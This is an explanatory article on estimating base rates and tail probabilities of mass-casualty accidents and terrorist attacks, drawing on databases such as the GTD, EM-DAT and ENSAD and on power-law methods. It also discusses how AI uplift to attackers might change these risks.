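# Mass-casualty disasters and attacks: how often they happen and whether AI makes them easier to cause

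## What is being estimated

A mass-casualty event is a single event that kills many people, such as a dam bursting above a town, a toxic gas leak from a factory or a bombing in a crowded building. Engineers were estimating the risk of such disasters in the nineteenth century, when they forecast floods on the Thames by combining the chance of high water, the chance that the defences would fail and the damage that would follow, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The nuclear industry, aviation and counter-terrorism agencies later adopted versions of this method. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), to find out whether AI systems make disasters and attacks easier to cause. This requires estimating how large the risk would be without AI and how far AI raises or lowers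 it.

### How many deaths

Counting mass-casualty events across countries and decades requires a fixed threshold, so the term here means a single event that kills at least a stated number of people. Doctors use a similar term differently. WHO's *Mass Casualty Management in Emergency Units* defines a mass casualty incident as a sudden surge of patients that overwhelms local medical resources. That definition suits hospital planning, but under it the same bus crash may qualify in a village and not in a capital.

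How often mass-casualty attacks happen depends heavily on the number of deaths used to define them. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) found 168,003 attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks by non-state groups. About half killed nobody. Some 554 killed more than 50 people, or eleven a year, and 149 of those killed more than 100, or three a year. Only four attacks since 1970 have killed more than 1,000, according to Vision of Humanity's *deadliest terror groups in 2024*. No terrorist attack has come near 100,000 deaths; the deadliest, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000.

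An analyst can estimate how often attacks kill at least 50 people by counting past attacks. At 1,000 deaths the count is only four, and it depends on how events are recorded. One of the four is the Hamas-led assault of 7 October 2023, which consisted of many separate incursions, so a compiler who logged each place separately might count only three attacks. At 100,000 deaths there are no attacks to count, so the estimate has to come from extrapolation, a model of how such an attack could happen, or expert judgement. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on AI developers, also uses the number 50, but it includes the seriously injured as well as the dead.

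Three attacks a year with more than 100 deaths is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per year, per plant or per group. Every base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past events the analyst treats as comparable. Here the class is all terrorist attacks worldwide over fifty years, which is a poor choice for many purposes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites Global Terrorism Index figures that place roughly nine in ten attacks, and 98 percent of the deaths, in countries in conflict. Spreading the world rate evenly over all countries would therefore badly overstate the danger in a peaceful one. A narrower class fits the case better but contains fewer events, and no formula determines how narrow it should be.

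### Accident, negligence and attack

In an accident, nobody wanted the harm and the people in charge took reasonable care. In a case of negligence, nobody wanted the harm either, but somebody responsible ignored a danger that they knew of or should have known of. In an attack, somebody wanted the deaths.

The line between accident and negligence is often hard to draw. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the water in some places rose higher than the levees' designers had planned for. Elsewhere the levees collapsed at lower water levels because the soil beneath them was weaker than the designers had expected. Whether the designers were negligent depends on what they could have found out. For prediction, the presence of an attacker matters more than the distinction between accident and negligence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and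 colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, threat modelling, for cases with an attacker.

An attacker who reads a risk assessment may change his plans because of it, whereas a safety valve that sticks once in a thousand uses will keep sticking at that rate whatever the plant's risk assessment contains. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a hypothetical example in which experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, so he picks the middle one. The attacks the experts ranked as most likely then have a probability of zero, even if the experts were honest and well informed.

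Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker has the resources for one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. Success would kill a million people. The defender can cut that toll to 100,000 by spending everything on one plan, or to 200,000 for either plan by splitting the money. A conventional analysis predicts B and puts all the money there. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would not and switches to A, which is undefended. Guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the money saves 576,000. The numbers are artificial, but in real cases too, the chance of each attack depends on what the attacker knows, and the defender usually cannot see that.

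### Frequency, chain and harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write risk as a product of three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts or triggers × probability that the whole chain completes × harm if it does

In an industrial accident, the trigger might be a pump failure. In an attack, the trigger is someone's decision to attempt it. Kempkey and colleagues use the same three terms for terrorism. If harm is measured in deaths, multiplying the three terms gives the expected number of deaths per year. Multiplying only the frequency and the chain probability gives the yearly rate of completed events.

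The middle term depends on the barriers between the trigger and the deaths. A barrier is anything that must fail or be overcome for harm to occur, such as a safety valve, a guarded material or a skill the attacker lacks. If every barrier must fail or be overcome, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities for each barrier, given that the earlier ones are already gone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for cyberattacks. It also gives the probability that an attacker passes a step that has two independent routes, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

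The words "given that" matter because failures can be linked. Two safety devices that each fail once in a hundred uses will fail together once in ten thousand if the failures are independent. If one flooded basement can disable both, the true figure may be close to one in a hundred. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Calculated risks can be far too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the nuclear industry's computed accident frequencies with a list of 99 actual events. For events costing more than a billion dollars, the computed frequency was about a hundredth of the actual one. Missed dependencies are one of several plausible reasons for the gap.

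The barriers to an attack can be summarized as its accessibility, meaning how much money, skill, material, time and secrecy someone would need to cause the outcome. Motive also holds people back. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups that depend on a local population's support risk losing it if they kill indiscriminately.

AI's contribution is called uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with AI than with other tools, such as a search engine. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means AI doesn't help, and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has given people a new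 ability.

The baseline risk is the estimated risk with no contribution from AI. It differs from a base rate, which is a count of what happened and already includes part of AI's effect if attackers had AI tools in some of the years counted.

An invented example shows where AI can make an attack easier. Suppose that in one country, some group sets out to commit a mass-casualty attack once every two years on average. To succeed, the group must make a workable plan, obtain a guarded material and avoid detection throughout.

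| | No AI | AI helps attackers only | AI helps both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance the plan is workable | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of obtaining the material | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that nobody notices in time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Completed attacks per year | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| Deaths per completed attack | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

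In the middle column, AI encourages more people to try, doubles the share of workable plans and makes a completed attack somewhat worse. In the last column, investigators also use AI to notice plots sooner, and hospitals use it to save more of the injured. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the attackers' gains into volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance of success) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims).

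The table also shows a limit on what advice can do. Perfect planning would raise the planning step from 0.3 to 1, which would multiply the risk by no more than 3.3 if the material stayed as hard to get and secrecy as hard to keep. A large uplift on one task can therefore change the risk only modestly if that task isn't the main obstacle. Kempkey and colleagues reason similarly about real attacks. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, but they are less sure about severity because physical obstacles remain. They say they are judging only the direction of the change, not its size.

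The National Research Council's committee found that multiplying the three terms works for floods and earthquakes but is inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because the terms influence one another. Brown and Cox's two plans show why if the attacker can now test both in advance. He gives up when neither would work, so the chance of an attack drops from 100% to 72%, which Brown and Cox count as a reduced threat. But every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An analyst who lowered the first term and left the second alone would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen. AI that helps people check their plans could have this kind of effect. The committee still accepted the three terms as a way to break a risk into parts. It is safer to use them that way, estimating each part and then asking how a change in one would affect the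 others.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

The invented country without AI suffers 0.003 completed attacks a year. To turn a yearly rate *r* into the probability of at least one event in *T* years, analysts use

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. The reasoning goes through the opposite case. Cut the *T* years into a great many short slices, each with a tiny chance of an event. The chance that every slice passes quietly is exp(−rT), and whatever is left over is the chance of at least one event. With a rate of 0.3% a year and ten years, rT is 0.03, exp(−0.03) is 0.970, and P comes to about 3%.

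Multiplying the rate by the time gives nearly the same answer as the formula while rT is small, but the answer is increasingly too high as rT grows. Over a century, multiplication gives 30% where the formula gives 26%. It doesn't work for frequent events. At a rate of three attacks a year, it gives a 300% chance of at least one attack in a year, when the actual chance is 95%.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that one event does not make another more or less likely. The second assumption fails when attackers copy each other. The first is easier to relax, because an analyst can replace rT with the sum of the rates for each year. For example, five years at 0.3% followed by five at 0.9% give a sum of 0.06, which means a 5.8% probability of at least one event.

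### Too few events, and a changing world

All of this depends on knowing *r*, which nobody knows well for the largest events. The National Research Council's committee noted that fifty to a hundred years of river measurements can only give an estimate of the rate of a thousand-year flood with very large uncertainty. Geologists can also look for traces of ancient floods, but terrorism leaves no such traces, and the committee called the record "essentially nonexistent" for attacks that have never happened.

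Even a long record of smaller attacks leaves the chance of a very large one uncertain. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate the chance that those four decades would contain at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September. The estimate ranged from 11% to 35%, because it depends mostly on the few largest attacks, whose sizes vary a great deal by chance.

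AI adds a separate problem because it may be changing the rate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI, so they have little to check a model against. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US Defense Department, concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred, and recommended working on smaller parts of the problem that people can test, such as the chance of passing one barrier with and without AI.

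It would take too long to learn from the record of attacks whether AI has raised their rate. In the invented country, the chance of ten years without a completed attack is 97% at the original rate and 91% if AI triples it. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence about which rate is the true one.

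## Counting past events

A base rate is the number of events that meet a definition, divided by a denominator such as the number of years, plants or people that the count covers. Ten years of one country's history are too little to estimate a rate reliably, so analysts use databases that cover many countries over several decades. The count and the denominator both depend on how the records were kept, and the compilers of the main databases have followed quite different rules.

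### Records of attacks

Tin and colleagues counted 554 attacks with more than 50 deaths in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which holds more than 200,000 records going back to 1970. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the database. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) requires an incident to be intentional, to involve violence or the immediate threat of it, and to be carried out by someone other than a state. The incident must also meet two of three further conditions: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal, it is intended to coerce or send a message to a wider audience, or it falls outside legitimate warfare. START tends to include doubtful cases and flags them so that users can drop them, which means two studies of the same database can report different totals.

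The GTD also requires the attackers to be "out the door", meaning that they have begun to carry out the attack. A bomb that fails to explode counts, but a plot that police break up during the planning does not. Because the GTD leaves out attempts that end while the attackers are still planning or finding materials, the share of its attacks that succeed is the chance of success for people who begin an attack. That is higher than the chance for everyone who decides to attack.

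START splits coordinated attacks into separate incidents. Four truck bombs that explode almost at once in different parts of a city count as four incidents, whereas a hijacking in which the hijackers also shoot two policemen at an airport counts as one. If each truck bomb killed 30 people, the database would show no attack with more than 50 deaths, even though the bombs killed 120 people in total. Each entry lists the reference numbers of linked incidents, so analysts can combine them, but they have to remember to do this themselves.

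Death tolls near a threshold are less certain than they look. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, when good sources disagree, GTD staff use the figure that most sources give, or the lowest if there is no majority. The toll includes attackers who die. When the press gives only one total for several attacks, the staff divide it among the attacks as best they can.

The cards for 1993 went missing before Pinkerton, the security agency that collected the early data, handed them over. START could find sources for only about 15% of that year's estimated attacks, so it leaves the whole year out. Tin and colleagues' fifty-year period therefore contains only forty-nine years of data, and dividing by forty-nine raises their rate from 11.1 attacks a year to 11.3.

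Changes in how people collected the data matter more. Researchers compiled the data for 1998 to 2007 after the fact, when some news sources had vanished. In 2012 START brought in software that sifts more than a million articles a day, and the number of recorded attacks jumped. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that differences before and after January 1998, April 2008 and January 2012 may partly come from changes in collection. A trend fitted through 2012 therefore partly reflects the new software. Counts of very deadly attacks should be less affected, because small or remote attacks are the most likely to be missing.

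START lost its funding while collecting data for 2021, and the published GTD data stop in 2020. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) instead uses TerrorismTracker, a commercial database with records since January 2007. According to HSToday's *Terrorist Attacks Decline Globally but Violence Surges Across Western Countries*, the index counted 5,582 terrorism deaths in 2025, down 28% from 2024. START cautions against comparing the GTD directly with other sources, so joining the two series at 2020 would first require checking how well they agree in the years they share.

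The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) ends about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No attacker in it had a chatbot of that kind, so its rates are close to a baseline risk. But comparing rates before and after ChatGPT's release requires a second database with different counting rules.

When a database changes which attacks it counts, attacks can seem to become more or less frequent. An older database, published jointly by RAND, a US research organization, and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) in Oklahoma City, covers only international attacks up to 1997 and adds domestic ones from 1998. Bogen and Jones (2005), in *Risks from Worldwide Terrorism*, found an average of 274 incidents a year before the change and 1,707 after it. They found no significant trend within the first thirty years, so the sixfold jump clearly reflects the new rule. Deaths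 per harmful attack did not jump in the same way, so the RAND-MIPT data are safer for studying how large attacks are than how often they happen.

The providers warned against using the data for "any sort of analysis, predictive or otherwise". Bogen and Jones analysed it anyway, partly to find out whether the apparent patterns were artefacts. They found that, outside Israel, the most harmful 2% of attacks accounted for about half of all the dead and injured. This matters for any count of this kind, because missing one very large attack distorts the total more than missing hundreds of small ones.

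### Records of accidents

The broadest record of accidents is EM-DAT, which researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have run since 1988. Under its *Entry Criteria*, the database includes a disaster if it killed at least ten people, affected at least 100, or led to a declared emergency or a call for international help. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues explain in *EM-DAT* that staff require two separate sources, count the long-term missing as dead, and record a phrase like "thousands affected" as 2,000, the lowest number it allows. About 36% of the 26,000 or so entries are technological disasters, most often transport accidents. The database excludes deliberate violence.

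The number of EM-DAT entries climbs steeply from the 1960s. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes most of the rise to better communications and organized data collection, and strongly recommends excluding pre-2000 data from trend analyses. EM-DAT's future is uncertain because US government aid, which Carbon Brief's *EM-DAT* puts at 90% of its roughly €300,000 annual budget, ended in early 2025.

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland keeps a database of energy accidents called ENSAD. It covers each fuel from the mine or well to the power station, because most of the deaths happen before the fuel is used to generate electricity. The institute's *ENergy-related Severe Accident Database (ENSAD)* lists seven criteria, any one of which makes an accident severe, including at least five deaths, ten injuries or 200 evacuees. The institute records deliberate attacks on energy infrastructure in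 a separate database, according to its *Risk Assessment*.

ENSAD lists 1,870 accidents with at least five deaths from 1969 to 2000, which together killed 81,258 people. Countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial states, had 79.1% of the accidents and 88.9% of the deaths. This comes to about 58 accidents a year, with an average of 43 deaths each. But the failure of the Banqiao and Shimantan dams in China caused 26,000 of the deaths, almost a third, and without it the average drops to about 30.

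Hirschberg (2016), in *Consequences of accidents in the energy sector*, gives worldwide figures for 1970 to 2008, again for accidents with at least five deaths:

| Energy source | OECD accidents | OECD deaths | Non-OECD accidents | Non-OECD deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, outside China | 88 | 2,313 | 164 | 8,153 |
| Coal, China | – | – | 1,440 | 25,821 |
| Oil | 179 | 3,383 | 351 | 19,376 |
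| Natural gas | 109 | 1,257 | 78 | 1,554 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 60 | 1,880 | 69 | 2,796 |
| Hydropower | 1 | 14 | 12 | 30,007 |
| Nuclear (immediate deaths) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 31 |

More than half of the accidents were in China's coal industry, and the Chinese count is too low because reporting there before 1994 was very incomplete. Hydropower outside the OECD had only twelve accidents, but they killed nearly as many people as all the coal accidents together.

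*Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition* (Spada and Burgherr, 2023) is the newest update. It runs to 2020 but covers only the OECD, and lists 113 severe coal accidents with 2,691 deaths, 214 oil accidents with 3,977 deaths and 127 natural gas accidents with 1,537 deaths. A 2014 explosion at the Soma coal mine in Turkey killed 301 people, which accounts for most of the increase in coal deaths since the 2008 figures. *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost of major energy accidents* (Kim, Ryu and Sovacool, 2021) lists 4,450 accidents from 1800 to 2018, but those from the age of steam are a doubtful guide to the risks of a modern plant.

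The threshold also affects which countries the counted events come from. ENSAD's severe accidents happened mostly outside the OECD. PreventionWeb's *JRC study of chemical accidents in the media during 2016-2017, for OECD* found that OECD countries had around 60% of the accidents reported in the media but less than 10% of the deaths. The likely reason is that a small leak makes the news in Germany but often doesn't in a country with fewer reporters. A high death threshold removes some of this bias but leaves fewer events to count.

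### Immediate and delayed deaths

Hirschberg's table lists 31 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which counts only immediate deaths and falls below a threshold of 50. Including delayed deaths, mostly from cancer, would put the toll far above it. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies estimated that up to 4,000 people in the most contaminated areas could die from the radiation. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute had earlier estimated the deaths over seventy years at 9,000 for Ukraine, Russia and Belarus and 33,000 for the whole northern hemisphere.

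Nobody can list the cancer victims of a reactor accident, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. Researchers instead estimate the doses people received and multiply them by an assumed risk per unit of dose. The resulting toll depends on the smallest dose they include and how far from the reactor they count.

Disasters that don't involve radiation can also cause delayed deaths. A flood drowns people and may then spread disease through dirty water. EM-DAT's staff acknowledge that indirect deaths sometimes outnumber direct ones, although their sources seldom report the indirect deaths. The GTD counts only direct deaths. A comparison between technologies should count the same kind of death for each, which is hard in practice. When Spada and Burgherr compare worst cases, their figure for coal is the recorded death toll from the Soma explosion, while their figure for nuclear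 power comes from a model and includes delayed deaths. They accept that a coal accident worse than any on record could still occur.

### Choosing the denominator

Between 1970 and 2020, OECD countries had 127 severe natural gas accidents and 113 severe coal accidents, but the coal accidents killed more people per unit of energy produced than the gas accidents. Dividing Spada and Burgherr's death counts by their production figures gives about 41 deaths per thousand gigawatt-years for coal, 27 for gas and 60 for oil. A gigawatt-year is the output of one large power station running at full capacity for a year.

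Deaths per unit of energy are a useful measure for a government deciding what to build, but a town below a dam needs to know the chance of failure per dam per year. *Severe Accidents in the Energy Sector* (Hirschberg, Spiekerman and Dones, 1998) uses this second measure for dams. It also gives separate rates for dams more than five years past their first filling, which are a sensible reference class for a town whose dam is old.

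A death rate for severe accidents should count only the deaths in those accidents. OECD hydropower had too few severe accidents to analyse, so Spada and Burgherr counted all 16 accidents with at least one death, which killed 116 people in total. They then multiplied the death rate by 45%, the share of accidents that killed five or more people. This understates the death rate from severe accidents. The nine smaller accidents killed at most four people each, or 36 altogether, so the severe ones killed at least 80 of the 116, or 69%.

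Attack rates are usually calculated per person. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022) divides the GTD's yearly averages for 2010–2019 by population and finds 1.45 attacks per million people worldwide and 0.3 per million in Western countries. Among particular groups, the rates were highest for Northern Irish nationalists (57 per million) and unionists (8), and lowest for American environmentalists and American opponents of abortion (both 0.01). The rates for British Muslims (0.5) and for people on the British right (0.6) and left (0.3) were close to the Western average.

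These rates depend heavily on who is counted in the group. Irish republicans carried out 24.7 attacks a year, which is 57 per million people if the group is the 434,000 who called themselves nationalists. The rate is 33 per million if the group is the 757,000 who voted for nationalist parties, and 262 if it is the 94,300 who had "a lot of sympathy" with republican violence. Membership of a militant organization would be a closer measure, but the available numbers are poor. One estimate for loyalist paramilitaries is 12,500 members and another is several hundred. Organizations also split and change their names, and some attackers belong to none.

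These rates also don't convert easily into rates of mass-casualty attacks. In Tin and colleagues' data, about one attack in 300 killed more than 50 people. If that share held for the republicans' 24.7 attacks a year, they would have carried out such an attack roughly every twelve years. But the deadliest bombing of the Northern Ireland conflict, at Omagh in 1998, killed 29. Most of the groups in rosehadshar's table had political aims that mass killing would have damaged, so a worldwide share that includes war zones is the wrong one to use for them.

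### Two disputed epidemics

Large events are often so few that one doubtful case decides the result. One example is the H1N1 influenza virus that began to spread in 1977, for which estimates of the death toll go as high as about 700,000. It was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they circulate, so this one had probably spent the intervening years in a freezer. It may have escaped from a laboratory or come from a vaccine trial that used live virus. An analyst counting laboratory leaks would include it only if it escaped from a laboratory, while one counting all epidemics caused by research would include it either way.

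The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. A World Health Organization advisory group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. The organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

Suppose an analyst wants the base rate of research-caused epidemics that killed at least 100,000 people, over the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, and these are the only two candidates:

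| Counted as caused by research | Events | Rate per year | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1977 influenza only | 1 | 1.25% | 9,000 |
| COVID-19 only | 1 | 1.25% | 190,000 |
| Both | 2 | 2.5% | 200,000 |

Analysts can weight each event by the probability that it belongs in the record. With invented probabilities of 0.8 for the 1977 flu and 0.3 for COVID-19, the record holds 1.1 events, which gives a rate of 1.4% a year and an average of 63,000 deaths a year. Raising the COVID-19 probability to 0.5 increases the rate only to 1.6% but the average deaths to about 100,000 a year. The probabilities are also disputed, so it is better to publish the results for each classification alongside the weighted result.

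### When the record is empty

An analyst who excludes both epidemics has a count of zero, and zero is not a sensible forecast. The useful question is how high the true rate could be without making an empty record surprising. By convention a result is surprising if its chance was below 5%. Since the chance of an empty record is exp(−rT), the limit for 80 years is the yearly rate *r* at which

exp(−80r) = 0.05

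This gives 80r = 3.0, so r is about 3/80, or 3.75% a year. At 95% confidence, 80 years without an event are compatible with any rate up to that. For n years without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Counting the 1977 influenza as an event would raise the limit to 5.9%.

A record with no events is easily consistent with rates well below the upper bound. At a true rate of 1.5% a year, there would be about a 30% chance of no events in 80 years.

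The 95% is not the probability that the true rate is below 3.75%. To calculate that probability, an analyst needs an opinion about the rate formed before looking at the record. Two common conventions for choosing that opinion have the effect of adding half an event or one event to the count, which gives a rate of 0.6% or 1.25% a year. The chance of at least one event in the next ten years is then 6% or 12%, compared with 31% at the 3.75% ceiling.

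Counting in plant-years instead of years makes it possible to estimate the risk for a smaller group of plants, but it doesn't change the estimate for all of them together. If 400 plants have run for 25 years without a disaster, that is 10,000 plant-years, and the ceiling is 0.03% per plant per year. For all 400 plants together, this comes to 12% a year, the same as 3/25. For a country with ten such plants, the ceiling is 0.3% a year, provided that its plants resemble the others.

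The estimate should include only comparable years. If attackers could have obtained a technology in only the last 20 of the 80 years, the upper limit on the rate of attacks that use it is 3/20, or 15% a year. Chatbots have been in general use for about four years. If a kind of attack hasn't happened in that time, we can rule out only rates above three attacks every four years for that period.

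## Estimating events larger than those on record

When a record contains no events of a given size, counting gives only an upper limit on their rate. If attacks become rarer with size in a regular way, analysts can also estimate the rate by measuring that pattern among smaller, more common attacks and extending it to sizes with few or none on record. Seismologists and hydrologists use the same approach for very large earthquakes and floods.

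### Heavy tails

Deaths in terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, which means the deadliest attack can be far deadlier than the second deadliest. In the data that Clauset and Woodard used, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, and the next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, killed about 500. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, so the tallest person in a large crowd is only a little taller than the second tallest.

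The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law. Above some starting size x_min, the share of tail events that kill at least x people is

S(x) = (x / x_min)^−(α − 1)

The graph of S is the exceedance curve. The density, which shows how common events of about size x are, falls as x^−α. The exceedance curve adds up all events of size x or larger, so its exponent is α − 1.

For attacks with at least 10 deaths, Clauset and Woodard found a density exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1, which gives an exceedance exponent of 1.4. Compared with attacks that kill at least 100 people, those that kill at least 200 are 2.6 times rarer (2^1.4 = 2.6) and those that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer. The ratio for a doubling or a tenfold increase in deaths is the same everywhere along the curve, which is why an analyst can extend it to larger attacks.

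### Clauset and Woodard's method

Clauset and Woodard tested whether the size of the 11 September attack was an outlier among the 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed that attack from the data so that it could not influence the result, then repeated the following procedure 10,000 times.

They drew a new dataset at random from the remaining attacks, with replacement, so that some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. Statisticians call this a bootstrap, and the differences between the resamples show how much an estimate varies by chance. To choose where the tail begins, they fitted a power law from each possible starting point and kept the one that made the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data as small as possible. Starting too low includes small attacks that follow a different pattern, while starting too high discards useful data. The fitted curve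 gave the chance F that a single tail attack kills fewer than 2,749 people. With n attacks in the tail, the chance that at least one is that large is 1 − Fⁿ. The estimate is the average of this chance over all the resamples.

The estimate was 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. Fixing the start of the tail at 10 deaths gave 30%, with an interval from 20% to 41%. The interval was wider when the start could vary because 15% of the resamples started the tail at 4 or 5 deaths, and those had heavier tails.

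Clauset and Woodard found that two other curves also fit the data. One was a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the other was a stretched exponential, whose exceedance curve falls as exp(−λx^β) with β below 1. Both eventually fall faster than any power law. They could not determine from statistical tests which of the three was right. The log-normal gave 11% and the stretched exponential 19%, which together with the power-law estimate make up the published range of 11–35%. Clauset and Woodard averaged over resamples but not over models, because a single average would have hidden the disagreement between models.

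### The sum by hand

The power-law estimate is easy to reproduce. In the data, Clauset and Woodard count 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. The chance that any one of them reaches 2,749 is

(2,749 / 10)^−1.4 = 274.9^−1.4 ≈ 0.000385

or about one in 2,600. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.38), or about 32%.

The result is sensitive to the exponent. Exponents of 2.3 and 2.5, both within the stated error, give 49% and 20%. The result also depends on where the tail begins. A power law with the original exponent that starts at one death gives only 18%, because it predicts that 4.0% of deadly attacks will kill at least 10 people, when 7.5% did.

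The estimate changes with the data used. The Global Terrorism Database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gives 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. Attacks by foreigners, which make up 12% of the original data, have a heavier tail and give 48%. That is higher than the 35% for all attacks, which can't be right because the full set includes attacks by foreigners. The intervals overlap, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that the exact percentages are not very reliable.

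### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack of this size in the decade from 2012 to 2021. They put 11 September back into the data and assumed that 8.3% of deadly attacks would kill at least 10 people, as in the previous decade. They did not try to predict the number of deadly attacks and used three scenarios instead:

| Model | 400 deadly attacks a year | 2,000 a year (the 2007 level) | 10,000 a year |
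|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The middle column uses the same calculation. Twenty thousand attacks in ten years include about 1,650 tail attacks, which gives 0.64 expected attacks of this size and a 47% chance of at least one.

No attack in that decade killed as many as 2,749 people. The Hamas-led assault of 7 October 2023, which came after the forecast period, killed about 1,200. *Hamas's October 7 Attack*, by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, ranks it as the third-deadliest attack since 1970, with 11 September first. The ranking leaves out several kinds of wartime killing, such as massacres during campaigns of ethnic cleansing.

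The decade passed without such an attack, but this is weak evidence about which model is better. In the middle scenario, the power law gave a 54% chance of no such attack and the log-normal gave 81%, so the outcome favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1. Only the power law with 10,000 attacks a year predicted the outcome poorly, giving it a 6% chance.

It is also unclear which column applies to the decade. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) counts nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014 and 8,473 in 2019. About half of all attacks kill nobody, so the number of deadly ones probably lay between the second and third scenarios, though this is a different database with different rules. Looking only at the deadliest attacks gives a cleaner check. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism* lists 54 attacks with more than 100 deaths from 2014 to 2017. Under the power law, each had about a 1% chance of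 reaching 2,749 deaths, so there was a 59% chance that none would.

In one of six commentaries published with the forecast, Mohler (2013) points out that the forecast depends more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve, as the table shows. He modelled a rate of attacks that fluctuates but drifts back towards its long-run average, and expected between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths in the decade. Using that range in the sum above gives a probability of between 32% and 68%.

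### Where the tail begins

The most damaging criticism concerns the starting point, which includes every attack that killed more than 10 people. Reich and Porter (2013) question whether the 853 other attacks in that group are comparable to 11 September. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extremes. Measurements of thunderstorms are therefore a doubtful guide to the extremes.

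They fitted a more flexible curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, whose exceedance curve above a threshold u is

S(x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ can vary separately. A power law is the special case σ = uξ, and a negative ξ means that sizes have a maximum. The estimates fell steeply as Reich and Porter raised the threshold:

| Attacks used | Number | Estimated ξ | Chance of an attack as large as 11 September |
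|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 9% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 |

The raw counts show the same bend. Extending the power law from 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths predicts 104 with at least 50, which is almost exactly right, and 40 with at least 100, which is somewhat too high. Mohler found a sharper bend in one class of attacks, for which Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37% chance. Using a curve in two pieces, with the second starting at 80 deaths, reduced that estimate to about 4%. Mohler explains that their method could miss such a bend because it looks for the widest gap between two curves, and far out in the tail both curves are too close to zero for the gap to be wide.

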